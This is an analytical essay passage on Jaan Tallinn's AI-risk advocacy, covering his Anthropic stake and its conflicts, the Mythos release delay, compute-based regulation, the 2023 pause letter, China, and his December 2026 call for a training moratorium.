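He kept investing anyway. In 2024 he told Hsu that he had delegated most of the work to a full-time team, but still took opportunities that he thought would make a company safer. Hsu asked whether he ever went to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, "because that wouldn't work".

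He also had doubts about safety research. In the same interview he called it a "double-edged sword", because companies almost immediately use advances in safety to make AI more capable. Researchers who understand a model better can also train it with less compute or get more out of it. He had funded safety research for more than a decade and was now moving towards what he called more direct action, such as legislation and mathematical or hardware constraints on AI. Two years later he told the film-makers that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", explaining that it is easier to be sure of having an effect than of having a good one.

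This weakens the case for his investments too. If a careful company's safety work also makes its models more useful, the company competes better and its rivals have to move faster to keep up. The problem is smaller for some safety work, such as a switch that turns off a data centre, which does not make the model inside it more capable.

### The Mythos delay

In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back the release of Mythos, its most capable model. Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped bring this about. "Not directly", he replied. He said the board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and events now moved so fast that they were hard to follow for someone who, like him, did not live nearby. He later added that he did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do.

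Tallinn's influence was always likely to shrink as these companies succeeded. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Hassabis now has to work within a huge corporation, and Anthropic took money from many more investors. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, about 650 times as much as the round Tallinn led. He may have displaced some careless money in 2021, but he could not displace a noticeable share of it now.

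Tallinn took no credit for the Mythos delay but thought it mattered. He had long said that companies would not regulate themselves, and called the delay the first serious counterexample. He said it also made people take AI more seriously, and on the day of the interview people outside the United States had been contacting him to ask about the model.

By Tallinn's own account, though, Anthropic had already waited before releasing Claude. Mythos may be a more serious example because the race was fiercer by 2026. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of the model and may ease the commercial pressure on rivals. More importantly, though, the company can still use Mythos to build a successor. Tallinn's greatest fear is that companies will hand AI development over to AI, and they can do that without releasing anything.

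A delay in training would come closer to what Tallinn wants. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the main stage of a training run, as Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026) notes. This is better evidence against Tallinn's old view of the companies than the Mythos decision, because it affects whether a more capable model exists. It doesn't refute his race argument, which predicts that if one company slows down, the others will carry on.

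### His stake and the conflict of interest

Forbes.kz, drawing on Forbes, says Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire, although Semafor already called him one in 2023. In April 2026 Hsu put his stake in Anthropic at about $10 billion, but warned that the number came from an AI model and could be "totally wrong". Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. Comparisons with later reports show only that the figure is possible. Cameron reports that Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so $10 billion would then have been about 0.8 percent of the company. It would also have been about half of each co-founder's fortune, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each in record IPO* (2026).

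Whatever the exact figure, Tallinn warns about an industry that has made him rich. Andrew Ng's charge of self-interested scaremongering could apply to any Anthropic shareholder who talks about extinction, though Ng did not aim it at Tallinn. Someone who shares Tallinn's fears could instead object that his investment and friendships give him reasons to go easy on Anthropic. Tallinn suspects that some sceptics dismiss the risk because they have money at stake, and he can hardly exempt himself from that suspicion.

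When one of the film-makers asked whether his "dual identities" were tricky to manage, Tallinn said they were, "a little bit", and gave the board seat as his example. He sees himself as someone who tries to catalyse good things, not someone who coordinates them behind the scenes. He also does not find it hard to stay on good terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. He said he worries about AI when he reasons about it, but his intuition, which guides how he gets on with people, is "kind of clueless" about the danger.

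By turning down the board seat, Tallinn avoided a director's duty to act in Anthropic's interest, which could have clashed with campaigning for laws the company opposes. But he kept his shares, so he still has a financial interest in the company's success.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is in a similar position. He was also among Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which he says he invested "to promote safety" and distances himself from the company. He fears that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control.

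Tallinn's public record suggests that his money in AI companies has not stopped him from speaking out. He criticised Anthropic by name in 2023, and his call for a moratorium appeared 16 days after the company's shares began trading. A halt on training would threaten the growth that new shareholders had just paid for. But it would also stop Anthropic's rivals from overtaking it, so it is hard to tell whether a halt would help or hurt him financially.

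## What he has asked governments and companies to do

### Regulating compute

In 2019 Tallinn told Palladium that governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of compute. He was not sure regulation was a good idea, and he did not want it to start yet. He chose compute because it is hard to hide. Outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is running, but they can count chips and see how much energy a site uses, even from satellites. If AI began to get out of hand, governments could then control compute as they control nuclear materials.

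He could be cautious because he thought there was probably time. His median estimate for AGI's arrival was the 2040s, though he put the chance of it within ten years at more than 1 percent. With 50 or 70 years left, he said, people could reform institutions gradually with very little resistance. With only ten, it was "pretty much hopeless to try to get governments up to speed". He now expects AGI within years rather than decades, but looks to governments anyway. This is fairly consistent with his earlier view, because officials need to understand much less about AI to stop a few enormous training runs than to write good rules for the whole industry.

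By April 2023 he wanted governments to use these controls, and on The Cognitive Revolution he explained the nuclear comparison in more detail. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy and is fairly easy to see, but the enriched material is much harder to control once it spreads. Similarly, only a few organisations could afford to train a frontier model, and governments could see where they did it, but a thief could copy the finished model. He therefore wanted governments to intervene at the training stage. He thought American export controls on chips for China had already made the problem much easier, but far from solved.

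Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, wrote in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that Tallinn hoped that within a few months the US government would make all AI labs register, and would then forbid any model that needed more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company would need about 3,200 chips running for 90 days to reach that limit. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, so inspectors could not rely on satellites to find the site and would need records of who had bought the chips.

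A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a company could stay within the limit and still build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. Dina reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ operations. A limit ten times looser than Tallinn's would have allowed most of them, so regulators would have to keep lowering the number.

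### Drafting the pause letter

Tallinn recalled that the Future of Life Institute held a catch-up call on 21 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The columnist Ezra Klein had compared the AI race to summoning minds, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had written about language models plugging into language, the "operating system of civilization". People inside the labs were also worried, but mostly said so in private. The institute wanted to create what Tallinn called common knowledge, where worried people know that others are worried too, and know that the others know it. A researcher who thinks she is alone may keep quiet, but she has less to lose by speaking if she knows that many colleagues agree with her.

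The institute chose to release the letter quickly rather than refine it, and Tallinn thought several more weeks would have made it much better. Chace gives 22 March as the publication date, only a day after the call. That leaves very little time for the different drafts Tallinn described, so one of the dates may be wrong. The institute's earlier open letters had received about a thousand signatures or fewer. Tens of thousands of people signed this one in the first few days, which caused technical problems and left Tallinn "completely blown away".

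The companies' leaders had often said that they might need to coordinate or slow down, but they never said when. Tallinn found this "a little bit suspicious", and one purpose of the letter was to ask them, "how about now?"

### Why six months

The drafters repeatedly added and removed the six-month figure. According to Tallinn's 2023 account, they finally kept it because people would learn something from the companies' response. If the companies agreed, everyone would gain confidence that a pause was possible. Companies that refused an indefinite pause could say they would have accepted six months, but they would lose that excuse if they refused six months.

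Three years later he gave Manifold a slightly different reason. He said that the pause "didn't happen" and that the institute had included a deadline partly to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention.

Some of this was already present in 2023. Chace reports the argument that failing to agree on a six-month pause would expose an unhealthy and uncontrollable competition, and the letter called on governments to step in if the companies would not pause. But in April 2023 Tallinn still thought the letter might bring about a voluntary pause, with "double digit uncertainties both ways". The letter was a real request as well as a test, and his later account emphasises the part that came true.

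The letter was hard to interpret as a test. A company might refuse to pause because its rivals would carry on, which is what Tallinn wanted to demonstrate. But it might also refuse because it considered its next model safe or thought six months would achieve nothing, and then a guarantee that everyone else would stop might not change its mind. Tallinn also admitted on London Futurists that he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. If a company suspected this, its refusal might not show whether it would have accepted a pause of only six months.

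The leading labs said little in public. Tallinn recalled that Sam Altman had appreciated the spirit of the letter but had a reservation, which Tallinn couldn't remember. On the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion and said the labs could not be left to regulate themselves, which is close to what Tallinn later concluded.

### What a pause would achieve

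Labenz asked which changes would make Tallinn comfortable with training the next model. Tallinn expected people to learn something just by living for six months with machines that could pass for human in conversation. Researchers could also study the models they already had. Neel Nanda, who had worked with DeepMind and Anthropic, had published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Tallinn was also interested in work at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley on testing what models can do. He hoped companies would eventually run such tests throughout training, so that they would learn what a model could do before training ended.

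He said only that "we're going to be in a better place 6 months from now", and did not promise that all this would make the next model safe. When Labenz pressed him for the conditions for ending the pause, he replied that society had to decide how much risk it would accept. He said the answer could not be zero, because a comet might hit the planet during their call, but he didn't suggest a figure. The Future of Life Institute's companion document, *Policymaking in the Pause*, was more concrete, calling for strict monitoring and regulation of the leading labs and more money for alignment research.

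Yudkowsky, whose essays had first persuaded Tallinn, argued in TIME that the letter did not go far enough. Other critics objected that a long pause would deprive people of what advanced AI could do for them. Chace pointed out that DeepMind hoped to use intelligence to solve everything else, possibly including poverty and death. Tallinn agrees that the benefits could be enormous, and told Labenz that life after surviving AI could be "unfathomably better than it is now". He thinks a pause would delay these benefits rather than remove them altogether, as extinction would.

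How much delay this justifies depends on the danger. Most people would probably accept a year's pause if it lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points. But if there is no danger, people would die of diseases that AI would have cured that year, and the pause would have no benefit to set against their deaths. Tallinn thought people who were unsure when superintelligence would arrive should be open to a delay. He found it harder to persuade those who, like Yann LeCun, were confident that it was far off, and said he knew of no valid argument for their confidence.

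### China and others who might not stop

Tallinn's answers about China have changed over the years. In 2019 he told Palladium that people in China were too busy making money to think much about ethics, but were more willing than AI researchers in the West to discuss long-term dangers. He said a professor who had worked on AI for 40 years would have a dismissive answer ready, whereas Chinese researchers were new enough to the field to think the argument through.

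In 2023 his main answer was that China did not seem to be in the race, or at least was not racing as hard as the American labs were against one another. He also thought the Chinese government would not tolerate anyone "pulling a Bing", meaning releasing an uncontrollable chatbot on its territory, and joked that a technology executive who tried it might disappear. He added that China was unlikely to erase the American lead in six months. Beyond two years or so, he said, the world would need international agreements on compute like those for nuclear weapons.

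By April 2026 those two years had passed, and he no longer relied on China being behind. He told Hsu that a pause needs international coordination and that Chinese officials have said they are open to it, though he does not claim to know whether they mean it. He thinks the main obstacle is that the people who could negotiate with China still dismiss AI as "some piece of nerd math". When one of the film-makers asked about the international treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said such a treaty would be easier to create if countries realised how much trouble they were in.

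His 2023 answer therefore works only for a short pause, and a long one needs the agreement he now asks for. China's willingness to talk is a reason to try, but governments would also need a way to check that nobody was training AI in secret. As he argued in 2019, training is easier to check than software because it uses energy and chips, but this is true only while it needs a lot of both.

On the London Futurists podcast, Tallinn was also asked about countries and people who might ignore any agreement, such as North Korea, Russia, criminal groups and rich individuals. According to the episode notes, $100 million projects become even harder when they are illegal. Tallinn accepted that states might one day have to take military action against someone who insisted on building the wrong kind of AI lab. If so, enforcing a compute limit could start a war, and he would have to weigh that risk against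 the danger from AI.

Tallinn argued that racing to build AI would be suicidal whatever others did. He said that even if a mass murderer were certain to kill your family, you would not kill them yourself. The comparison works for someone who believes that every version of the technology is deadly. But a government may believe that it can build AI safely and its enemy cannot, in which case building it first would look like self-defence. To persuade that government, Tallinn would first have to convince it that its own engineers could not control the AI.

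A pause also creates a problem known as hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, the first company to resume can make a much bigger jump than it could have before. More groups will also be able to afford dangerous training runs. Tallinn guessed in 2023 that perhaps a dozen organisations could attempt a successor to GPT-4 within two years. Even so, he believed a pause would provide time to make AI safe or to work out how to stop people building it once hardware was cheap.

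### From open letters to public demand

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called in a one-sentence statement for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A December 2023 biography on a Singapore government website lists Tallinn as a member of the center's board, but this does not establish that he signed the statement.

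The earlier statement asked nobody to stop doing anything. The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, was more demanding. Tallinn told Hsu that it called for broad agreement among scientists and society before anyone rushes to develop an AI that people would probably lose control of. The pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. The new statement set no length and depended on agreement instead, which made it harder to dismiss as arbitrary but left open who would decide that enough people agreed.

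Tallinn told Hsu that his strategy had changed over 17 years. At first he supported the few small groups that worked on AI risk and tried to make the subject respectable, especially in universities. This was the purpose of the Cambridge centre. The Future of Life Institute brought researchers together. Many people considered its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a massive success, but the London Futurists notes say that it had little lasting impact. Later Tallinn and the institute spoke to legislators. They wanted rules like those in other industries, so that AI companies could not expose everyone else to the harm they cause. In 2026 he said that this effort "really hasn't gone far with this US administration", and he was turning towards public demand for rules.

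He thought politicians would find it easier to act if voters cared more. He said people in the West tell pollsters that AI is bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad in the world. He suspected that intense conviction among either the public or the elite would be enough to bring about a pause.

Tallinn thinks campaigners should "just say what you're actually worried about" and admit that the other problems need attention too. He rejects the strategy of talking about jobs, which worry voters more than extinction does, and hoping that the resulting laws also slow AI down. He argues that solving a related problem may not solve the one he fears. A government could, for example, protect workers with generous payments or retraining and still leave companies free to train whatever they liked. But his approach requires him to win support for a fear that, as he acknowledges,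 most of the public does not yet share.

He hopes demonstrations will help. In April 2026 he said he considered OpenClaw, a program that lets AI act as an agent, a net benefit so far because it lets people see what the latest models can do, although many things could go wrong with it. Most of the risks would exist without it, he said, but nobody would see them. He made a similar argument in 2023 about people experimenting with early agents that were still incompetent. He also advises politicians to use AI themselves, watch how quickly it improves, and not underestimate where the trend is going.

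He also wants a broader group of people to take part, because those who chose to worry about AI early on were drawn to an abstract problem and are not typical of the public. He dislikes the word "doomer" and suggested "anti-extinctionists" instead.

### The call for a moratorium

In December 2026 Tallinn asked for more than he had in the pause letter. Dina reports that he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI is not kept under human control. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". He called for a moratorium on training, and according to Daily Baltic, he wants people to use the time to prepare the next steps more cautiously and with greater awareness.

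His proposal would let people keep using today's models, which makes it easier to accept. Hospitals and software companies would keep the tools they depend on, and AI companies would still have products to sell. The proposal also fits the danger he describes. An existing model can write code and suggest better training methods, but it cannot produce a successor unless somebody runs the training, so a moratorium on training would break the cycle. Researchers could still collect improvements during the moratorium and use them all at once when it ended, so the problem of overhang would remain.

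Governments would also have to define training. Companies first train a model to predict text, then teach it skills such as coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Dina reports that Kaplan objected that a limit on this measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier. A moratorium that covered only the first stage would have the same weakness. Covering every stage would avoid this, but could also stop companies from retraining a model to fix a security flaw.

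The BBC also noted that some critics see calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and that others dismiss stark predictions as hype. The first criticism is weaker against a moratorium than against most rules. A halt would freeze the leaders' advantage over newcomers, but smaller companies could catch up in products built on existing models, and the leaders would lose the next generation of models, on which they are spending heavily.

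Tallinn told the BBC that he didn't think any government had realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. But he considered the Trump administration's decision to block the release of an Anthropic model a step in the right direction.

The decision is good evidence that even a government that generally prefers light regulation can overrule a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence that a government can enforce a moratorium, because officials can easily see whether a company is offering a model to the public, but they would have to know about a training run before they could stop it.
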